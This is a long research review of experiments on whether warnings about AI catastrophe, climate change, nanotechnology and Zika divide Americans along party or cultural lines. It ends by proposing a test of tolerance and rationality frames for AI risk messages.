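Talking to someone from the other party can reduce hostility more than reading about them, though the effect again seems to fade. In one experiment in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Americans talked with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day. Their hostility fell by as much as it had risen over roughly two decades, but the improvement disappeared within three months. In Britain, *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that a discussion raised sympathy for the other side's voters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (d = 0.43) among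 about 300 people. The benefit was smaller when the two people disagreed. That is discouraging for a campaigner who wants to discuss AI risk with skeptics, since they have much more to disagree about than people describing their perfect day.

In real conversations, it is hard to tell whether people respond to the other person's party or to what that person says, because the two usually go together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separated them by using a chatbot. In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position. They then had up to four exchanges with the chatbot, which spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers expected the largest benefits when the chatbot expressed an opinion unusual for its party.

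The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Affective polarization was 5.3 points lower than in this group among people whose chatbot agreed with them but belonged to the other party (the starting average was 47.5). The gap they perceived between the parties on the issue was also 9.6 points smaller (the starting average was 49.5). When the chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them, the reductions were 3.1 and 4.6 points.

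These improvements looked similar but came about in different ways. People who found an ally in the other party felt warmer towards that party, while people who argued with someone from their own party mainly felt colder towards their own. The second result counts as less polarization on the usual measure, but few people who promote tolerance would aim for it.

The evidence for the role of expectations is also weaker than the title implies. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants, as they would expect, reduced affective polarization by 3.0 points, almost as much as a disagreeing chatbot from their own party. The 3.0-point reduction disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. In a direct comparison that the researchers had not preregistered, surprising conversations reduced polarization by 2.7 points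 more than predictable ones. The study also had no group that went without a conversation. If talking to a supporter of their own party who agrees with them makes people more partisan, part of the apparent benefit comes from avoiding that effect.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and only one effect remained. People who had argued with a chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party's supporters on the issue than the comparison group did.

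### Whether less hostility brings less disagreement

After the chatbot conversations, participants liked the other party more and thought it less distant, but their own positions on the issues they discussed did not change. If AI warnings work the same way, a Democrat who hears that a Republican shares her fears about AI might think better of Republicans, but the gap in concern between the parties would stay the same.

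Voelkel and colleagues also measured whether people rejected facts that favor the other side, such as the lawful election of the other party's president. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, but only five significantly reduced this bias. Treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce the bias more, with a correlation of 0.45. With only 25 treatments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.72, so the link could be strong or close to zero. The results may also not carry over to AI warnings, because readers of those have to judge an uncertain prediction rather than a matter of record.

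Experts tend to overestimate how much reducing animosity also reduces support for political violence. Before the results came out, 98 academics predicted how each treatment would perform. Their forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 between a treatment's effects on the two outcomes, but the actual correlation was −0.02.

One of the 25 treatments was a warning of catastrophe. Participants watched a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and then answered questions about how they could protect democracy. The treatment reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points, the second-largest reduction of any, and made people less likely to deny the results of recent presidential elections. But it was also the only treatment that raised support for partisan violence, by 2.3 points from an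 average of 10.8 in the control group.

The increase came mainly from the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that these participants may have reacted to the Capitol footage, since many Republicans regard those events as a legitimate protest. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the megastudy was not designed to compare subgroups, so the explanation needs a separate test. Researchers could show the same video with and without the footage. If Kahan is right about identity-protective cognition, the warning should backfire only when it includes scenes that conservatives see as an attack on their side.

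## Experiments on warnings about climate and new technologies

The video about collapsing democracies warned of a political danger, so some viewers may have taken it as an attack on their party. But an AI catastrophe would harm people in every party, as epidemics and climate change do. Experiments on such dangers have produced conflicting evidence about how easily a warning divides people. In three experiments led by Dan Kahan, people with opposing values responded differently to the same facts. In much larger tests of climate messages, most messages had small effects that were similar on both sides. None of these experiments used a tolerance frame, so they mainly help explain when a division exists that such a frame could reduce.

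### Nanotechnology

In the 2000s, few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In polls, the few who did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that the rest of the public would come to like the technology as they learned about it, an idea called the familiarity hypothesis.

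Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, found no support for this idea in an experiment on about 1,850 people, reported in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. Some participants read balanced information about nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits, and others read none. The researchers also measured everyone's values on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after its members).

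Without the information, people with different values had similar opinions of nanotechnology. After reading the same text, hierarchical individualists tended to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while egalitarian communitarians tended to think the opposite. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies reports in *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that liberals and conservatives also moved apart, as did white and African American participants.

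The result also explains why the polls were misleading. People who said they were familiar with nanotechnology were much more likely to hold hierarchical and individualist values, so they were the most inclined to like it anyway. Somebody could make the same mistake about AI. Even if the people who have read most about extinction risk are also the most worried, reading about it might not worry everyone else.

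This experiment is the closest precedent for a warning about a technology that the public barely knows. As with the more speculative dangers of AI, participants had little personal experience of the subject, experts were both promoting the technology and worrying about it, and neither political party had an official position. The experiment shows that people can divide over a new subject even when no politician has told them what to think. If people responded to AI warnings in the same way, readers who value free enterprise would pay more attention to AI's potential economic benefits, and egalitarian readers to the danger.

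There are two reasons to expect an AI warning to divide readers less than the nanotechnology text did. The nanotechnology text described both benefits and risks, so each group could concentrate on the half it preferred, whereas a leaflet about extinction describes only risks. Many people have also already used AI and formed some opinion of it, so a short text should affect them less. Still, the nanotechnology result gives reason to doubt that an even-handed presentation will prevent division, because the groups split after reading balanced information, which is close to what a rationality frame would provide.

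John Gastil, a member of the team, thought attitudes to nanotechnology might divide as they had on nuclear power and climate change, once the technology became more prominent. It never became that prominent, and neither party has taken it up as an issue. People's values may make them ready to disagree about a technology for many years without a public conflict, if politicians have no interest in starting one.

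### Zika

The mosquito-borne Zika virus, which can cause birth defects, alarmed Americans in 2016 without dividing them politically. Advocacy groups had begun to link the virus to illegal immigration or global warming, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, tested how such links affect readers.

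Participants who read neutral information about Zika did not divide along cultural lines. When the information linked the virus to global warming, people with opposing values had different emotional reactions. When similar information linked the virus to illegal immigration, the two groups' reactions reversed. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the politically charged material also made people worse at understanding sound public health information.

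The reversal is good evidence for identity-protective cognition because it is hard to explain in other ways. If egalitarians were simply more anxious about disease, they should have reacted more strongly to both versions. Fear of death and belief in a just world cannot explain it either, since the virus was equally dangerous in both. However, the experiment measured people's reactions immediately after one article, so it does not show how long the division would last as people read ordinary news about Zika.

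If people do not yet associate AI risk with either party, as with Zika, a campaigner can choose which associations to give it. A leaflet might blame the danger on greedy billionaires, or on technology companies that censor conservatives. Either version would please part of the audience, but on this evidence it could also lead the rest to associate worrying about AI with their opponents. Leaving out such themes may prevent more division than adding a line about tolerance.

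### Geoengineering and the choice of remedy

Identity-protective cognition should also make people reject a warning if they dislike the remedy it implies. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. The experiment went as follows:

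1. A third of the participants read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. Another third read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The control group read about a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of traffic lights.
2. Everyone then read the same alarming article about climate change. It reported that the planned limits on emissions would not prevent a series of catastrophes, and that the world would face climate risks for more than 1,000 years even if all emissions stopped at once.
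3. Participants rated how valid and convincing the article was, and how much of a danger they thought climate change posed.

Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations lower, so the gap between the groups was about 0.37 standard deviations smaller. Each change has a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.59 for the narrowing. The remedy clearly affected the gap, but more than half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians, who were already concerned about the climate, giving the article lower ratings.

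Kahan and colleagues regard this as a success because they wanted people to judge the article with less hostility, whatever they concluded. A campaigner who wants more concern about AI might disagree, because recommending a remedy that conservatives like would narrow the gap but might lose her some of the support she already had.

Participants who read the geoengineering story were about as divided as the control group, who read about traffic lights. The geoengineering and emission-limits groups differed because the story about emission limits drove people further apart, especially in the United States. The choice of story affected how people judged the article, but the gap between the two cultural groups in concern about climate change itself did not vary significantly. Presenting a warning with a better remedy may help it get a fair reading without changing how worried each side is.

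In the experiment, participants who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. Some scholars had feared that talking about geoengineering would instead give people false hope and make them complacent. The result suggests that a leaflet on AI can mention promising safety research without making readers stop worrying, although people may be more easily reassured about a danger they have only just heard of.

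Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the experiment's premise was wrong because the alarming article did not reflect scientific opinion. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the stories, since every participant read the same article, but it makes the results harder to interpret because readers who doubted the article may have had good reason to. A more serious problem is that the stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies, and the pictures could account for part of the effect. The story about emission limits had pictures of smokestacks and of women under a banner reading "SAVE THE CLIMATE", while the other had drawings of impressive machines.

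AI risk, like climate change, has several possible remedies that appeal to different people. One leaflet might ask for an international treaty, and another for American engineers to build better safeguards. If the geoengineering result carries over, readers of one leaflet would disagree among themselves more than readers of the other about the same evidence of danger.

### Dire warnings and belief in a just world

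Kahan's experiments varied what a warning was associated with. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who also developed moral reframing, studied whether a warning's bleak tone can make it self-defeating. Their 2011 paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, tested the prediction that people who believe strongly in a just world will discount a bleak warning.

In the first of two experiments, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their skepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students then read a dire message that either presented the problem as solvable or offered no solution. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the message with a solution reduced skepticism and the one without a solution increased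 it. The message without a solution did not increase skepticism among those whose belief was weak.

The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 online participants in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences, half of them working on sentences suggesting that justice always prevails and the others on sentences suggesting that it often does not. After watching frightening videos about global warming, the first group was more skeptical than the second and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

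These results support ending an AI leaflet with a workable remedy, but the experiments are much too small to settle the matter. A study of 45 people in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. In the first experiment, the difference between the two messages' effects on strong and weak believers would have had to be even larger for the same chance of detection, about 1.1 standard deviations if half the students were in each group. Climate messages rarely have effects nearly that large, so the published effects are probably exaggerated or due to chance.

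Ten years later, Feinberg co-wrote *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which described psychologists as still divided over whether dire messages and solutions interact in this way. A study with more than 400 times as many participants as the two experiments combined provides better evidence on dire warnings.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

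The gloomy climate message, one of eleven that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested, told participants who worried about melting glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" in a young adult's lifetime. Participants rated their emotions before and after reading it. The control group read a passage from Charles Dickens.

The message had different effects on the four outcomes:

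| Outcome | Effect on participants overall | Liberals compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | None detected in either group | No significant difference |
| Support for climate policies | No clear change | Less favorable among conservatives by 1.7 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share climate information | Up 12.1 percentage points | Not tested, but sharing rose even among skeptics |
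| Trees planted | Fewer | Fewer in both groups |

Vlasceanu and colleagues estimate that the gloomy message reduced policy support among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate, up to about 65 on the 100-point scale. Yet it made many people with similar beliefs more willing to share climate information. A campaign group that judged an AI extinction video by how often people shared it could therefore think it was winning over skeptics when the video was reducing their support for regulation.

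However, the evidence that the message divided people on policy is weak. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues tested whether each of the eleven messages affected liberals and conservatives differently, and only the gloomy one showed a significant difference in policy support (p = 0.033, interval 0.15 to 3.33 points). Even if none of the messages had a polarizing effect, eleven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 43% of the time. The finding by level of belief is not separate confirmation because it comes from the same experiment. It also relies on an estimate of participants' prior beliefs, which the researchers calculated from answers people gave after reading the messages.

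The lack of other differences is more informative, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a polarizing effect of about 2.3 points (the standard error of the policy result was 0.81 points). None of the eleven messages significantly divided liberals and conservatives on belief, and three raised both belief and policy support in both groups: examples of successful collective action, a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, and a letter from one's future self. The collective-action message said there was still time to make a difference and described successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer. This is roughly the hopeful ending Feinberg and Willer would recommend. But no participant read it together with the gloomy message, so it is unclear whether it would have made the gloomy message less harmful.

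The strongest signs of polarization were in how many trees people planted. Liberals and conservatives in the control group planted almost the same number, but six of the eleven messages reduced planting significantly more among conservatives. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how long each message took. In eleven tests, about 0.5 such results would be expected by chance. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives are less willing to do something for the environment when it is presented as a solution to climate change. This resembles the Zika result, in that an activity both sides had been equally willing to do became divisive after people read about a political subject.

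The explanation isn't certain, because even the control group learned that the trees would help to fight climate change. Still, the result suggests that studies measuring only opinions can miss effects on behavior. An AI message might leave both parties equally concerned but make one less likely to sign a petition or call a member of Congress.

The study is an imperfect guide to American politics. It classified participants as liberal or conservative by whether they were in the left or right half of their own country's sample, so a "conservative" in one country might count as a liberal in another. Only about 13% of participants were American. The most successful messages had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries than worldwide, so polarizing effects could be larger there too.

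### Tests of the most popular climate messages

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar et al., 2026) avoids those problems. It first reports five replications of three highly cited strategies, which involved 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people. It then tests the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans.

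Six of the ten messages significantly changed several attitudes, by one to four percentage points. They were about equally persuasive in both parties, which counts against the idea that a text designed for conservatives should work better on conservatives. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

The experiment found little difference between the parties, but it could have missed modest differences in how they responded to individual messages. With ten messages and a control group of equal size, each comparison would involve about 2,460 people. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points between a message's effects on Democrats and on Republicans. A message that moved Democrats by four points and Republicans by one could easily have gone undetected. It would have been easier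 to detect a pattern of all ten messages working better in one party, and Voelkel and colleagues report no such pattern.

Earlier work had already suggested that framing has little effect. In 2016 Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported two survey experiments that justified climate policy by its benefits for jobs and innovation, for communities or for health, instead of by the danger of climate change. They concluded that simple reframing was unlikely to increase public support. Those frames gave people new reasons to support a policy. Adding a sentence about tolerance or careful thinking changes a message much less, so it would probably have an even smaller effect on support.

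### Why some experiments find division and others do not

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. The dire-message experiments were tiny, so there is little reason to believe them over the experiment in 63 countries. Even in a large study, small national samples can make a message look divisive. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report that telling people how many of their compatriots consider climate change an emergency raised belief by 5% in the United States but lowered it by 7% in Romania, and they attribute such reversals to differences between countries. But the 411 Romanian participants were split into twelve groups of about 34. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about six points, compared with about 1.4 in the United States, so the apparent backfire in Romania could easily be due to chance.

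Kahan's experiments are harder to dismiss because they were fairly large. If half of the participants were in each cultural group, the nanotechnology experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 percentage points between the groups on a question that split participants evenly overall. Three other differences may explain why he found more division than the climate megastudies did.

He compared people with strongly opposed values, whereas the megastudies compared parties or the two halves of a population. If a third of Republicans were hierarchical individualists, and a message lowered concern by 15 points among them but did not affect other Republicans, the party average would fall by only five points. A comparison of Democrats and Republicans might miss that change.

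The megastudies were also about a subject that already divided people. Nearly everyone in the control group knew which side was expected to worry about climate change, so another message could not teach them that. Readers of the nanotechnology and Zika material did not already associate those subjects with a side. The megastudies mainly compared different arguments and exercises, whereas the Zika and geoengineering experiments changed the political meaning of the same information. On Coppock's account, arguments should move both sides in the same direction but group cues may not, so the two sets of results are compatible.

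Kahan's results are less convincing because they all come from projects he led. They are reasonable evidence that a partisan theme or an unwelcome remedy can divide people, and the climate megastudies are better evidence that a bleak tone does little to polarize belief. For a writer of AI warnings, the important difference between the precedents is whether the public already connects the danger with one party. As long as the public doesn't connect AI risk with a party, nanotechnology and Zika are the closer comparisons, and carelessly associating it with one could do more damage than it would on an issue that is already partisan. If AI risk has become partisan like climate change, a single leaflet is unlikely to make the division much worse, and a new frame is equally unlikely to repair it.

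## Randomized experiments on AI risk messages

Experiments with messages about AI should show whether AI risk is more like Zika or climate change. So far they mainly show that warnings make people more concerned. Few researchers have compared the effects on Democrats and Republicans, and most of those who tested warnings collected their data in 2024 or earlier. According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become much less favorable toward them and Republicans more favorable. Readers from both parties might therefore now disagree about a warning that united them in 2024.

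### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on catastrophic warnings. Critics often complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. To test this, Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

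The table compares people who saw the catastrophic headlines with people who saw none. The p-values include a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
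| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How serious present harms would be | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely present harms are | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines moved people by 6 or 7% of the five-point scale's range, about what Coppock would expect from a short persuasive text. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. In the June study, the 95% confidence interval for the same rating runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, at least among Americans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, accepts that these results count against distraction in individuals, but points out that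 extinction warnings could still affect which problems governments and funders take up, an effect that no survey of individuals can show.

It is less clear that the headlines made people expect a catastrophe, since someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone and still consider that outcome very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi realized that their February question mixed capability with likelihood, so they later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. For catastrophic risks, however, their article reports the headlines' effects only on perceived capability. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that the texts "amplified fears", which is a stronger claim than those ratings support.

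The article reports no results by party. The samples were balanced for ideology and the data are public, so another researcher could compare liberals with conservatives, but the comparison would reliably detect only large differences. Judging by the precision of the June results, that study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale between the effects on two equally large political groups. This is slightly more than the average effect of the headlines, so the warning could have worked twice as well on one group without producing a significant difference. The first two studies also asked about petitions and AI policy, and a researcher could compare those answers by ideology too.

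### Articles about AI's benefits and harms

A longer text can have a larger effect. In a May 2024 experiment published in Science Communication, some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read a similar article on its harms, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the positive article promised personalized teaching, while the negative one warned that students might never learn to write. The analysis included 829 readers of the positive article, 877 readers of the negative one and 1,330 people in the control group.

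On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on everyday life by 0.80 points, and the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points. It changed views on regulation much less, raising the importance people placed on federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The positive article did not significantly change views on regulation.

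The estimates may be somewhat off because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. If people with little interest in AI were more likely to be removed, the remaining readers would have differed from the control group before reading anything. The removals might also explain why the control group was so much larger.

The experiment did not test a catastrophic warning on its own, and the article gives no results by party. The article recommends comparing demographic groups and attributing the same message to scientists, interest groups or political parties. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), one group saw images with a one-sentence warning that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such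 sentence. If that warning had so little effect, a sentence about tolerance or careful reasoning may have even less.

### Fear, hope and individual victims

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* is Johanna's summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, the experiment that comes closest to comparing different framings of a warning about catastrophe. The post is undated, but the survey copied questions from a 2023 poll and a reader's comment mentions an American presidential election, so the study is almost certainly from 2023 or 2024. Its results therefore predate the split in opinions of AI companies along party lines.

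The 1,200 American participants read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fear article, 9% gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third as large as in the control group. Terror management theory and just-world belief suggest that some people will respond to a hopeless warning by denying the danger. If many had done so, the lowest rating should have been more common among these readers than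 in the control group. A few people may still have reacted this way, since the overall shares don't show how any individual would have answered without the article.

Readers also said whether they supported a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. It was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant, so the study does not show that hope wins more support for regulation. The fear article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. A campaigner might therefore choose a different tone for each policy, though a pause and a permanent agency differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differed.

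Johanna suggests that the hopeful article won support for regulation because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This explanation is plausible and fits Feinberg and Willer's advice to end a dire message with a solution. But Johanna randomly assigned the articles and not readers' confidence in regulation, so people who already trusted government may have been both more confident and more supportive whatever they read.

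In a reply to a reader, the author said that Republicans saw more risk than others but were less supportive of regulating AI. This describes the parties' general opinions, not how the articles affected them. If each group had about 300 people, comparing two groups would reliably detect a difference between the parties' responses only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. Still, the pattern would be harder for a campaigner to address than a gap in concern. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous but distrusts regulators does not need a more frightening warning, and a more tolerant one might not change her mind about regulators. Proposing a different remedy might persuade her, as the geoengineering experiment suggests.

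The author acknowledges other weaknesses in the study, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so some feature other than emotion could explain the differences.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which also predates 2025, 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about AI harming either an identifiable victim or many victims described through statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about an individual raised it more. The researchers attribute this difference to vividness. An extinction warning has no real victim to describe yet, so a writer who wants this advantage has to invent one or address the reader directly.

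### A politician's statements about jobs

A much larger experiment tested a politician's statements about AI, though they concerned unemployment rather than catastrophe. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which has not been peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement on AI and automation, and the rest read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, listed possible gains and losses, and promised both kinds of policy. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

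| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. With groups this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a left-right difference of about seven points in the pessimistic statement's effect on support for intervention. That difference is as large as the effect itself, so the result rules out strong polarization but not moderate polarization.

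There is better evidence that people moved towards the view they had initially opposed. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic statement reduced it only among people who had been pessimistic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people defended their existing opinions. It may be partly because pessimists were already likely to mention job losses, so the pessimistic statement could raise their concern less.

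Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, but they measured polarization by how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one, not by how far apart supporters of different parties were. Even by this measure, the statements increased polarization in some groups, including people over 65 and people with negative feelings about technology.

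The balanced statement comes closest in these experiments to a rationality frame, since it presented both sides and admitted uncertainty. It made people more supportive of intervention but less willing to sign a petition, and those still willing to sign were more likely to choose the balanced petition. A campaigner who presents AI risk even-handedly might find that readers accept the case for action but feel less urgency. The result is more encouraging than that of the nanotechnology experiment, where balanced information split people with different values, but comparing the two properly would require dividing participants the same way. Although Battiston and colleagues asked about the cultural values that Kahan uses, they list ideology, but not those values, among the traits that made no significant difference.

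About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The American election and the fall of the German government in between may have displaced what people remembered. In the main survey, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

### Party labels on AI policy

The politician in those statements was fictitious, so the experiment could not show what would happen if Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides. To test a party cue, researchers have to keep the position the same, randomly vary who is said to support it, and measure whether participants' own support changes.

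Toscano and Stone (2026) report a related experiment in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Each respondent heard about one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, to limit state regulation of AI, or to speed up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

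Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make the companies liable. Reactions to limiting state regulation, known as federal preemption, varied by state. In the states that Trump won by the largest margins, supporters of both parties reacted very badly to Republican candidates who supported preemption. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters favored such candidates. A simple comparison of the two parties would have hidden this disagreement among Republicans.

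The experiment tested how a position on AI affects support for a candidate, but not how a candidate's party affects support for the position. It still indicates whether politicians have a reason to make AI a partisan issue. If voters on both sides reward a candidate for holding AI companies liable, neither party gains much by opposing liability. However, Toscano and Stone warn against taking what people say about how they would vote too literally. Their institute had also publicly opposed preemption before the survey. In addition, protecting children is an easier cause to agree on than preventing extinction.

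The same survey could easily have included a true test of cues. Respondents read statements by public figures, with the names removed, and said whether they agreed. For example, 44% agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against ordinary workers and serves a rich elite. If a random half of respondents had seen Hawley's name, comparing the two halves would have shown how much the name affected agreement among supporters of each party.

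Two polls mentioned Donald Trump, but neither can show whether his name affected the answers, because neither asked a random half of its respondents the same question without it. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May, and 77% supported a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems before release after reading that Trump was considering it. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and about 70% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. The Republicans might have supported testing, and the Democrats might have opposed the bill, even if Trump had not been mentioned.

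Political scientists have used better designs on other subjects. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Mullinix on taxes and another policy. Participants read that the parties were far apart or close together, and that the issue was or was not important to them personally. They also saw no endorsements, the endorsements expected from the parties, or the reverse. Reversed endorsements help because they separate a party's name from the policies people associate with it. In an AI version, some participants could read a warning from a Republican who wants strict regulation, and others the same warning from a Democrat.

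An experiment that adds party labels to AI risk messages would have been easier to interpret a few years ago. *How new issues become polarized* studied legislators in the early years of AI policy and found broad support in both parties, partly because legislators had no established party positions to follow. By now some respondents will have their own idea of where the parties stand, so a party label may add little.

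### The missing test of tolerance and rational thinking

None of these experiments added a tolerance or rationality frame to an AI warning, and there may be no published experiment that did. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, whose results are not yet available. Its registration describes a study running from August to November 2026, in which people say what consequences they expect from AI, reflect on a randomly chosen aspect of their identity, such as their economic identity, and then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. The study should show whether the identity people have in mind affects which problems they care about, but it does not test whether tolerance or careful thinking makes them less defensive.

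A direct test would need four groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | A text of the same length on an unrelated subject |
| Plain warning | A neutral introduction, then a warning that AI could escape human control and kill most people |
| Tolerance frame | An introduction saying that Americans disagree about this and that every side deserves a fair hearing, then the same warning |
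| Rationality frame | An introduction asking readers to consider whether they would trust the same evidence if it pointed the other way, then the same warning |

The introductions should be a paragraph long, since Bingaman's experiment suggests that a sentence has very little effect. They should come before the warning, since the experiments by Simon and colleagues suggest that asking people to think carefully afterward is too late. The warning should not mention a party or a remedy, because either could divide readers whatever the frame.

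Participants would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year, say whether they support a particular law, and choose whether to send a real message to Congress. To measure hostility, they would rate the writer of the warning, people who disagree with them about AI, and supporters of the other party. A tolerance frame might improve these ratings without changing anyone's beliefs, as the chatbot conversations did.

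Researchers could detect defensiveness by giving half of each warning group sound evidence and the other half evidence with an obvious flaw. If a rationality frame makes people reason better, they should find the sound version more convincing relative to the flawed one, whichever party they support. If it only helps them defend their party's view, Democrats and Republicans should get better at finding fault with whichever version they dislike. The parties may not currently have views on extinction to defend, so the researchers should also ask participants where they think each party stands.

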